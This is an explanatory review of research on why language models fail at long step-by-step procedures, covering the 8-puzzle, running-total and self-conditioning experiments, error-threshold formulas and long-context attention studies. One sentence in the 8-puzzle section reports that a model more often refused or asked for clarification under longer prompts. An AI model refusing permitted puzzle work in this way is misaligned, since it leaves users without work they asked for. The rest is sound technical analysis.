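Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, the 8-puzzle has no short rule for every move, so it tests a different kind of algorithm. Eight numbered tiles sit in a 3 × 3 grid with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Each of the 181,440 solvable arrangements can be solved in at most 31 moves. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models the same 50 puzzles under three prompts, without tools and with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

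The plain prompt gave only the rules, the goal and the answer format. The chain-of-thought prompt added three worked examples that wrote out the board after every move. The algorithm-style prompt worked through the same three boards with a search procedure. The procedure scores each board as f = g + h, where g is the number of moves so far and h adds up how many squares each tile is from its proper place, and it prioritizes moves that lead to low scores. In the first example, tiles 8, 5 and 6 are each one square out of place, so h is 3. Moving tile 8 lowers h to 2, while the other two moves raise it to 4, so the example moves tile 8.

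These are the shares of puzzles each model solved on its first attempt:

| Model | Plain prompt | Worked examples | Search algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | about 8% | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 2–6% | 2–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the strongest model, GPT-5-Thinking, gained. The last two columns give the cleanest test of the algorithm itself, because both prompts use the same boards and show the state after each move. GPT-5-Thinking solved 15 puzzles with the algorithm and 11 without it, but with one attempt at each of 50 puzzles, that difference could easily be chance. The gap between 15 puzzles and about 4 under the plain prompt is more convincing. However, the plain prompt asked only for the final list of moves, so the gain may have come as much from showing the working as from the search method. GPT-5-mini more often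 refused or asked for clarification under the longer prompts.

The algorithm-style prompt leaves much for the model to work out. Its examples take three, five and six moves, and nearly every move brings a tile closer to its place. Random puzzles usually take much longer, and a solver must often move tiles away from their places for a while, so it has to keep track of several unfinished lines of play. The examples barely show this. The published prompt also contains mistakes. One example lists tile 6 as a possible move when the tile next to the gap is 5, and two of the scores are wrong. These mistakes are unlikely to explain the low success rates, but they are unfortunate in a test where models often failed by making illegal moves.

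Further attempts helped more than the choice of prompt. The researchers restarted failed runs from the last valid board, up to three times. In the version with the most help, they also told the model what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. GPT-5-Thinking with the algorithm-style prompt then solved 68% of the puzzles. Each solved puzzle took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough. Some of the gain came from saving progress, since Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 2% to 18% with the plain prompt and no feedback.

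In a last test, a program kept track of the board, listed the legal moves and asked the model to choose one at a time. No model solved any of the puzzles. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the state. That may be right, but the set-up also took away most of what a planner needs. The model had to answer with a single number. The run ended as soon as any earlier board came up again, but the model saw only the current board and the previous move, so it had no record of which boards to avoid. The prompt also left out the search algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether the algorithm would have helped.

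### Comparisons from 2026

*PRIME* (2026) starts from a detailed prompt for algorithmic problems and removes one part at a time. Accuracy fell most without the instruction to check each candidate position systematically, dropping from 83.8% to 58.9% in a model with 8 billion parameters, from 94.3% to 78.6% in one with 30 billion, and from 96.4% to 88.3% in one with 120 billion. Removing the instructions about answer format lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. So supplying a procedure can help a great deal, at least on these tasks.

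*PRIME* interprets the smaller drop in larger models as a sign that they have already absorbed the constraints in training. But removing the checking procedure multiplied the smallest model's errors by about 2.5 and the largest model's by about 3.3. By that measure, the largest model relied on the procedure at least as much as the smallest, and made fewer errors to begin with.

Strong current models do use help when they lack an idea. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collects human-written puzzles, some with hints. On the 40 puzzles with hints in one test set, removing the hints lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints. On the other 215 puzzles, where the prompt was the same both times, accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 points, so the effect of removing hints is well above the noise. However,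 a hint is not an algorithm, and these puzzles are hard because the solver has to discover something. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, models already know the method but have to carry out a great many steps.

Raju and Netrapalli come closest to a controlled comparison on a long, repetitive task. They asked models to add two numbers of equal length, first with no method specified, and then with a prompt that told them to split the numbers into digits and follow a set procedure, without using the word "addition". With no method specified, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied erratically with length, which the researchers attribute to the model switching between methods. With the set procedure, its accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer, but it fell smoothly, like that of the other two models.

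Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately when the prompt gave it a different procedure. The task was to multiply 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. The revised prompt told the model to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, then multiply the polynomials and convert the result back. This labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than either Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. The models could already multiply, so the benefit probably came from a procedure that was easier to execute. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the improvement to the labels, which they designed to help attention find the right digits. But the polynomial method also makes the model write out more intermediate results, which could have raised accuracy even without the labels.

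## The view that small errors accumulate and breed further errors

A model may be able to do every step of a long procedure, get nearly all of them right, and still fail, because an occasional error is enough and a longer procedure gives it more chances to make one. A stronger version of this view adds that each error makes further errors more likely, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Both versions would explain why putting the algorithm in the prompt often makes so little difference, since a missing method is not the cause of the failure in either.

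If errors only accumulate, a model should be as reliable at step 90 as at step 1, and the share of flawless runs should follow pⁿ. If errors also cause further errors, reliability should drop after an error and hold steady without one.

### Reliable steps, short runs

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion on their running-total task, in which the model looks up one word and adds its value each turn. They told the models to answer without written working. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that was 99% accurate at every turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

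The first turn is easier than the others, though. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. Later turns also require addition, and the total tends to grow, typically reaching several hundred by turn 100. These harder steps may explain some of the gap between the first turn and the rest.

The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up words without keeping a total, and at adding two unrelated numbers. When they had to add a given number to their own running total, their accuracy slowly declined. The full task, which combines the lookup with the running total, was even harder. So the models could do each operation, as the view requires, but a step inside a long procedure was less reliable than the same operation alone.

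The slips probably also depend on the particular numbers and history in the model's context, rather than occurring at random, so the model tends to repeat them when asked again. If errors were independent, asking for several answers at each turn and taking the most common one should remove most of them. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a majority of five answers would be wrong only about once in 860 turns, and the 50% horizon would rise from about 14 turns to about 600. When Sinha and colleagues tried voting with Gemma 3 12B, it helped only slightly. Setting the temperature to zero also left the trends unchanged. Errors that depend on context can still accumulate over a long procedure, because each turn brings new numbers, but retrying won't get rid of them.

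### Planting mistakes in the history

Turn accuracy, the step accuracy at each turn, also fell as the conversations went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes: the context was getting longer, and it contained more of the model's own errors.

One experiment separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of context length by rewriting the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. The context was the same length in every condition, so any difference between conditions must come from the errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier reply was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose.

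Larger models stayed much more accurate as tasks got longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the number of planted errors in the history rose, which is the self-conditioning effect.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors breed further errors because of how models learn. Much of their training consists of predicting the next piece of text, and in a transcript full of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples to imitate. The planted errors are artificial and may differ from those a model makes by itself, but because the experiment holds length fixed, it provides much better evidence than a drop in accuracy as the procedure gets longer.

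A possible remedy is to show the model only its most recent turns, which are enough to keep a running total. This improved accuracy considerably, and showing fewer turns helped more. However, the improvement can't be attributed to reduced self-conditioning alone, because limiting the turns shortens the context as well as removing old mistakes.

The researchers also looked for the effect in AI agents by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept repeating an unsuccessful action. They caution that it is hard to say objectively which steps are correct in such tasks. An agent might also repeat an action because it cannot generate a better one.

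### What self-conditioning can explain

Self-conditioning cannot change how many runs are flawless, because a flawless run contains no earlier mistakes for the model to condition on. The share of flawless runs depends entirely on how accurate the model is when its history contains no errors.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains a simple equation that can illustrate this. The chance of failure at step t is a base rate q, plus a constant c times the expected number of earlier errors. It follows that the chance grows as q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 0.02, it reaches about 7% by step 100, averaged over all runs. But the share of runs with no error in 100 steps is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, exactly as it would be without self-conditioning. (The paper offers the equation as a rough intuition and does not fit it to data.)

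So self-conditioning can explain why turn accuracy falls, but not why Qwen3-32B's first mistake usually came so early. Those early mistakes must come from the difficulty of the steps after step one, from the growing context, or from both.

The effect of earlier errors on later steps matters more when a model can still reach the right answer after a mistake. The formula pⁿ assumes that models never repair their errors, but sometimes they do. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in a correct piece of written reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model explicitly corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and got the answer wrong in 28%. If old errors in the context make repairs less likely, they will reduce the number of correct final answers.

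Those were ordinary questions, where a model can often reach the right answer despite an incorrect line. This is harder with a running total, because the next step uses the wrong number. Models also seem to rarely revise an answer once they have given it. Panda and colleagues compared the first answer in each output with any later ones, and found that counting a correct later answer raised average accuracy by well under a tenth of a percentage point.

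### Do reasoning models escape?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error experiment with Qwen3 models that generate reasoning tokens before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a pattern. Or the models may have avoided the effect because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started fresh. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

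If so, the models were presumably adding up all the words again at every turn. That would protect them from earlier mistakes, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition of turn accuracy, under which a freshly computed total would count as wrong whenever the last recorded total was wrong. The paper doesn't explain how it scored such cases.

Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still self-conditioned when their history contained faulty working. In this test the old working stayed in the context, because the models stopped reasoning step by step if it was removed. The Gemma models were also trained differently from Qwen3, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. When asked to recheck their totals, the Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

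Other research suggests that reasoning models are only partly protected. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 of them a problem and a failed attempt at it, and told them to check the attempt before solving the problem themselves. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, and that of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 52% to 18%. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88% on these problems and from 88% to 82% on 13 from the following year. Gemini 3 Pro was unchanged on the first set and fell from 94% to 90% on the second.

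Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the solutions that models produced after seeing a failed attempt were closer to it in structure than the solutions they produced without seeing it.

This test is harsher than a running total because the model sees a complete, plausible solution to the same problem, often one it didn't write. In a running total, it sees its own earlier answers to different problems. This difference may be why Qwen3 models resisted the influence of earlier errors in one study but not in the other.

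A model that is accurate on clean prompts won't necessarily resist earlier errors either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how well a model's accuracy on each spatial reasoning problem predicted its accuracy on the same problem when two earlier turns contained wrong answers. The rank correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

### How far models got in a single turn

Reasoning made a much larger difference when Sinha and colleagues put many steps into a single turn. They gave models a list of words and looked for the longest list that each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written working, even very large models failed beyond about six words. With reasoning, these 2025 models reached the following lengths:

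| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied rate of slips, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | One in 9,800 additions |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | One in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | One in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | One in 540 |

The last column comes from solving pⁿ = 0.8 for each model. The lengths are approximate because the researchers ran each frontier model only 20 to 50 times. They also report only one threshold per model, so the results can't show whether accuracy followed pⁿ at shorter lengths.

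Models can add a list in any order, so this task is less sequential than it looks. Sinha and colleagues therefore also had models multiply a chain of 2 × 2 matrices. Without writing out their work, no model could reliably multiply even two. Reasoning again let models handle substantially longer chains.

### When two steps come at once

The jump from one step to two is hard to explain with the accumulation view. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) studied this jump with finite-state machines. Each machine is in one of a fixed set of states, and a table lists the next state for each combination of current state and action. The prompt listed every rule in ordinary words, such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk". The model then received one action per turn and replied with the new state.

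On a machine with four states and five actions, larger Qwen models did better, but the best, with 235 billion parameters, had a task accuracy of only about 50%. Smaller models' turn accuracy declined over the conversation. Samiei and colleagues attribute the decline to self-conditioning, but they did not plant errors or supply a clean history, so the longer context could equally be the cause.

The models were then given two actions in a single turn. A model that handles one action correctly 98% of the time should handle two correctly about 96% of the time, but accuracy fell far below that. When the models could reason first, they wrote down the state after the first action and then applied the second, and accuracy largely recovered.

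A slightly higher chance of error cannot explain that collapse, which looks more like an architectural limit on how many dependent steps a model can do without writing anything down. The view that errors accumulate is more plausible for models that write out each step, since they never have to do two steps at once.

Accuracy also depends on how a procedure is divided into turns, even when the total number of steps stays the same. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with a moderate number of moderately complex ones. The division wouldn't matter if every step carried the same independent risk of error.

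#### Many actions or many states

Samiei and colleagues also compared two machines with 80 rules each. One had 2 states and 40 actions, and the other had 40 states and 2 actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 50 steps with about 50% accuracy on the two-state machine and 100% on the 40-state machine.

They conclude that models struggle to pick the right rule when many actions branch from each state. But the two-state and 40-state machines have the same number of competing rules. On the two-state machine, the current state appears in 40 rules and the action in two. On the 40-state machine, the state appears in two rules and the action in 40. On both, the model must find the one rule out of 80 that matches both the state and the action. The order of the list may matter more than the branching. If the rules are grouped by state, the two candidates for each state on the 40-state machine are next to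 each other. Shuffling the rules would be an easy way to test this.

The paper also leaves unclear how bad a score of 50% is, because it defines task accuracy both as being in the true state and as having made no earlier mistake. These definitions differ on a two-state machine, where a second error can cancel the first. A score of 50% is chance under the first definition, but under the second it means the model got about 98.6% of its steps right.

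### A threshold instead of a constant rate

Raju and Netrapalli also assume that small errors accumulate, but in the model's internal values rather than in steps that either succeed or fail, as in the constant-error formula. In their formula, these values are always slightly off, but the deviations don't show in the output until they are large enough to change a token.

They imagine an ideal transformer that always gets the task right, and assume the real model acts like a copy of it with slightly wrong weights. At each token of the answer, the two produce slightly different vectors, and the real model outputs a wrong token if the difference is longer than some threshold. The answer is therefore correct as long as the largest difference stays below the threshold.

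To turn this into a formula, they assume that the largest deviation can point in q different directions, roughly one for each plausible wrong token. Its size in each direction follows a bell curve across different inputs, with a standard deviation that grows in proportion to the length c. The accuracy is then

a(c) = P(Z₁² + … + Z_q² < q / (r c²))

where the Zs are independent standard normal variables and r measures the noise. The paper writes this with an incomplete gamma function, which also allows q to be a fraction. For q = 2 it reduces to

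a(c) = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

The table compares this with a constant error rate, choosing both curves so that they cross 50% at length 100:

| Length | Constant error rate | Threshold formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 1% |

The threshold curve stays almost flat, drops quickly, and then tails off more slowly than pⁿ. A mixture of easy and hard inputs, each with its own constant error rate, could not produce the flat part. Raju and Netrapalli say it is clearly visible in their data.

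They also explain why errors at different steps should not be independent. A model uses the same weights throughout an answer, so if it misrepresents an early token, the mistake affects every later step that uses that token. This would fit the failure of majority voting in the running-total experiment, where repeated attempts seemed to go wrong in the same places.

#### How well the formula fits

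The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. Most of the prompts stated the procedure. For example, one gave a starting number and two lists, with instructions to repeatedly multiply by the next item of the first list and add the next item of the second. Another included pseudocode for choosing non-adjacent items from a list so that their sum is as large as possible.

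The formula fit nearly all the curves well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and it slightly overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists. On the Tower of Hanoi, the fitted values imply a 50% horizon of about 130 moves for Pro, 70 for Flash and 37 for DeepSeek R1.

This is good evidence about the shape of the decline but weaker evidence about its cause. The formula has two adjustable numbers, while pⁿ has one, and other accounts can also produce a plateau followed by a steep fall. For instance, if the chance of a slip rises in proportion to the step number, accuracy follows exp(−kc²), which has the same general shape until accuracy becomes low.

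The fitted values of q are also hard to interpret. On the multiply-and-add task, q was about 14 for Flash, 3 for DeepSeek R1 and 1 for Pro, although all three models faced the same possible wrong answers. For Pro on addition with a set procedure, q was 0.56, which makes little sense as a number of directions. Raju and Netrapalli also tried letting the standard deviation grow with the square root of the length, as it would if the small deviations were uncorrelated. This version fitted about as well as the other, which they preferred mainly because it gave smaller values of q. The data therefore don't settle how the deviations combine.

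None of the studies clearly shows a curve that follows pⁿ. Raju and Netrapalli's curves fall faster in the middle. In the running-total task, turn accuracy declines, though a constant error rate would keep it level. Small errors could still be the main cause of failure if their rate can vary with length and history.

### Is a skipped step a small error?

So far, a failure has meant a wrong value in an otherwise complete procedure. Models also skip steps, stop early and fail to give an answer, and the arithmetic tests by Panda and colleagues show how common these failures can be.

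The 15 models they tested were all openly available and had between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. Over the whole benchmark, gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate at 60%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 57% and Kimi K2.5 at 56%. Two of the 7-billion-parameter models scored 2% or less, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall on longer procedures.

Average accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps, while the share of outputs with an answer in the required form fell by about 25. Missing answers could therefore account for more than half of the average decline, if all those runs would otherwise have been correct. But two of the strongest models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each lost more than 55 points of accuracy while their share of usable answers fell by only 12 or 13 points, so most of their extra failures were wrong answers.

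The researchers also counted the numbered steps in each model's working. As procedures grew longer, the rate of incomplete working rose by 54 points in Qwen3-4B and 46 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But incomplete working doesn't always mean that the model skipped the computation. The prompt included an instruction to show every step and a later one to output only the tagged answer. A model that followed the second instruction would appear to have skipped every step, and gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer with no visible steps.

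#### Values from further back

In the simplest procedures, each step uses the result just before it. Panda and colleagues also wrote versions in which a step could draw on any of the last two to seven results. Letting steps draw on any of the last seven lowered average accuracy by about 24 points.

This suggests that models lose track of earlier values or pick the wrong ones, although the researchers did not count such mistakes directly. A longer look-back also lets a procedure multiply two earlier results, which can make the numbers much longer, so some of the loss may come from harder arithmetic.

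The size of the numbers also complicates the rest of the benchmark. In the researchers' example prompt, each step combines the previous result with the input y. After 95 steps, addition gives x + 95y and multiplication gives x times y⁹⁵. The largest correct answers in the benchmark, about 9,560 for addition and 10¹⁹⁰ for multiplication, match these formulas for inputs near 100. A step near the end of a long multiplication procedure is therefore far harder than one at the start.

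The scoring makes this worse because the Python program that computed the reference answers keeps only about 16 significant digits for decimal inputs. A model that multiplied very large numbers exactly could therefore be marked wrong.

Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Several models stayed accurate on addition and subtraction, where the numbers stayed small, even in procedures of 95 steps. They may have executed every step reliably or, for addition, noticed that a single multiplication gives the same result.

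#### Which failures the view covers

Whether a failure counts as a small error depends on what sets its probability. In a running total, the main types work out as follows:

| Failure | Effect on the total | Would it follow pⁿ? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Off by the size of the slip from then on | Yes, if the additions stay equally hard |
| Wrong value looked up | Off by the difference between the two values | Yes, if each lookup is equally hard |
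| One step skipped | Off by the missing item | Yes, if a skip is equally likely anywhere |
| Early stop | All remaining items missing | Only if the risk of stopping is the same at every step |
| No usable answer | Nothing to score | Not if it depends on the format or the token limit |

Skipping a single step is no worse than a slip here, and sometimes it does no harm. In one of Panda and colleagues' published procedures, the last line doesn't use the result of the fourth step, so a model could skip that step and still get the right answer. In the bracket test, by contrast, skipping a pair puts everything after it in the wrong position.

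Early stopping is the hardest failure to fit into this view. A model might stop because it loses its place, which could happen at any step. But it might also start abbreviating because the procedure is long. The risk would then depend on how many steps remain, and even early steps could be affected.

Researchers could test this view by scoring only the first five steps of procedures with 5, 50 and 95 steps. If small errors fully explain why accuracy falls on longer procedures, those five steps should be about equally accurate in each case, apart from any effect of the longer prompt. The Apple group's Tower of Hanoi results suggest that they might not be, since Claude sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

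## The view that long inputs weaken attention

Another explanation for the decline is that the steps get no harder, but the model becomes less reliable at finding what each one needs as the context grows. It has to pick out the right rule, the next item or an earlier result from more tokens. Most procedures come with more to read as they get longer, and any procedure adds text to the context once the model writes out its steps. The Tower of Hanoi prompt is barely longer for 12 disks than for ten, so prompt length can't explain why Claude sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 than with ten. If long contexts do make the model less reliable, adding irrelevant text should lower accuracy even when the number of steps stays the same.

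### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a step depends on one token, and its relevance score is higher by d than the score of each of n competing tokens. Putting these scores into the attention formula and cancelling the common factor gives the relevant token a weight of

e^d / (e^d + n)

No single competitor becomes more attractive as the input grows, but each one adds to the denominator:

| Score gap d | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
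|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

To hold the weight steady, d has to rise by about 4.6 each time n grows a hundredfold. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that d cannot keep rising in a trained transformer with a finite vocabulary. Its scores stay within a fixed range, so every weight must shrink towards zero as n grows. The theorem doesn't show that this happens at any length people use. A d of 20 would keep the weight above 99% against a million equal competitors.

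In practice, competing tokens rarely have equal scores. At d = 5, one wrong token with the same score as the right one takes as much weight as 148 ordinary competitors, so a few near-matches can draw more attention away from the right token than pages of unrelated text.

### How a model can compensate

The formula describes one attention head with a fixed gap, but training can change the gap. Doubling all the scores raises d from 5 to 10, which raises the weight among 10,000 competitors from 0.015 to 0.69. Some designs scale the scores with input length. Multiplying them by s log n makes the weight 1 / (1 + n^(1−sd)), which does not shrink as n grows if sd is greater than 1.

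Other designs replace the formula. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses one that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If k tokens share the top score and the rest are far enough below, each of the k gets 1/k of the weight, however long the input is. Keeping only the k highest-scoring tokens also limits how widely the weight spreads, but *DashAttention* (2026) points out that some systems bring dilution back by averaging over several heads before selecting tokens.

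An ordinary transformer also has many heads in many layers. Different heads can attend to the same item by its content or by its position, and later layers can use what earlier ones have selected. In a running total, for example, each step needs the most recent subtotal, which a head can attend to by position however many older subtotals there are.

Even a small attention weight may be enough for the model to recall an item. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studies a task in which the model reads instructions to write or ignore a bit, and must recall the last bit written. The network can learn to make the "ignore" items contribute nothing to the weighted sum, and a later rescaling step can restore the size of the remaining signal. Adding "ignore" items then makes no difference, but extra "write" items still take weight from the last one. By the same reasoning,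 text that is easy to recognise as filler should do less harm than more steps of the same procedure.

### Measurements of attention

The clearest measurement of dilution comes from a search task. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to read a collection of documents and output the identifying code of the one that answers a query. On one dataset, the model chose correctly 96% of the time with 500 documents, but 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens.

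The researchers split the output of one attention layer into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from the rest. The total output shrank by only about a third, but the right document's share of it fell from 91% to 1%, so nearly all of what the layer passed on came from the wrong documents. At 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads still ranked the right document first for a third of the queries, but the model gave the right code for only 19%.

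Sharpening the scores in proportion to log n raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17%, and restricting later layers to a shortlist of 256 documents raised it to 19%. These gains are good evidence that dilution caused some of the model's errors. But most of the fall from 96% probably happened because the larger collections contained more documents that looked like good answers. A conventional search system built on the same base model also fell from 96% to 20%, even though it encodes each document separately and so has no dilution between documents.

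*Limitations of Normalization in Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2025) also found that attention in GPT-2, an older model, became worse at separating informative tokens from the rest as it selected more tokens. Neither study involved a procedure with many steps.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) comes closer to state tracking with the N-back task. The model reads a series of letters and labels each one by whether it matches the letter N places earlier. Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The context always showed the correct answers for earlier letters, so a model's earlier mistakes could not affect its later answers. The models still performed much worse as N rose from one to six, even though the input stayed the same length.

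When a model missed a match, its attention was usually on the correct line. The heads that mattered most for the task favoured a neighbouring line over the correct one on only 16% of misses at N = 2 and 7–8% at N = 3 and 4. Sharpening those heads barely improved how well the model separated matches from non-matches. Weakening the information about which letters appeared at all other positions improved it about twelve times as much. The models seem to have found the right letter and then confused it with others when deciding.

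Each series had only 24 letters, so this result can't rule out dilution over thousands of tokens. Gong also counted attention as on target if the right line received at least as much weight as the lines just before and after it, which could happen even if that line received a small share of the total. The small benefit from sharpening is stronger evidence against dilution, because sharpening should have helped a lot if the weight had been spread too thinly.

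### Longer inputs, same work

Researchers can test the effect of length directly by adding irrelevant text while keeping the problem the same. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the information in a problem and the question about it. In their simplest task, the prompt gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. With roughly 7,000 tokens of essays in between, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 96% to about 37%, while its success at reciting the problem word for word fell by only 8 percentage points.

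Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space. Llama still lost 48 points on the sums at 30,000 tokens, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length. On the other tasks, Gemini got better at school mathematics with padding, while Claude lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions, a drop Du and colleagues don't explain. The published figures for Claude on sums and on coding are identical at every length, so one set is probably a copying error.

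In a further test, the researchers masked the padding, which means that the model could not attend to it at all. The number of competitors n was then the same as in the short prompt, but accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
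| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Coding | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Dilution cannot explain these losses, because masked tokens receive no attention weight. Only the distance between the information and the question changed. Du and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few examples of such distances in training. If so, this was a failure of length generalisation, at least for these two small models.

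Distance doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. When Du and colleagues put the blank space before the problem, keeping the information and question together, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. This padding was visible to the models and could compete for attention. Masked padding before the problem would have removed both the competition and the added distance, but Du and colleagues do not report that combination.

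The phrase "perfect retrieval" may also overstate the result. The models recited the problem in one run and solved it in another, so a correct recitation doesn't prove that they found the same values when solving. Copying a passage may also be easier than picking out three variables from a list of 50, because each copied word helps the model find the next.

Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) ran a larger study of the same kind, *Context Rot*. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked 18 models a question that the sentence answered. Accuracy fell as they added text, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence had less wording or meaning in common. Adding even one similar but wrong sentence lowered accuracy further. These results support the idea that information gets harder to find as the text gets longer. But every version of the task needed only one fact, so they don't show how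 length affects accuracy on a procedure with many steps. Chroma, the company that ran the study, also sells a database for searching text, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that long prompts work badly.

Additional text can lower a model's accuracy even when the text is useful. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the record of a rock-paper-scissors match and asked which strategies the players were using. Lengthening the record from 100 rounds to 1,000 did not improve the models' accuracy and often lowered it. A standard statistical method identified every strategy correctly at every length, so the first 100 rounds already contained enough evidence. However, the models had to infer a rule in this task, whereas an explicit-algorithm prompt supplies it.

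### Recall and state tracking in LEAPS

If long inputs caused errors only by diluting attention, looking up a fact in a long text should get harder along with tracking a state through it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in open models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. One state-tracking task describes 100 tables, each with three balls hidden under five cups. The input then lists swaps of cups, and the model must say where the balls on one table end up. Longer inputs contain more swaps, but the amount of state stays the same.

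The next table gives recall as a percentage. The six state-tracking tasks use different scales, so the table gives their average score in standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and lengths.

| Model | Recall, 8K | Recall, 128K | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 100.0% | 99.1% | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, base | 95.9% | 98.1% | 0.46 | −0.20 |
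| Kimi Linear, base | 98.6% | 97.7% | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 99.9% | 37.8% | 0.51 | −0.45 |
| Naive guessing | – | – | −0.16 | −0.40 |

In the first three models, state tracking fell to roughly chance while recall hardly changed, so these models could evidently still find a particular fact among 128,000 tokens. Llama is an exception, as are some older Qwen3 models, whose recall dropped to zero at that length. Yen and colleagues note that the input and output together can then exceed a model's context window, in which case scores near zero reflect a hard limit on input more than a gradual loss of attention. Some reasoning models also ran out of output budget before giving an answer.

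The pattern also held for stronger models with longer inputs. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were nearly perfect on recall but often did no better than naive guesses on the three simplest state-tracking tasks.

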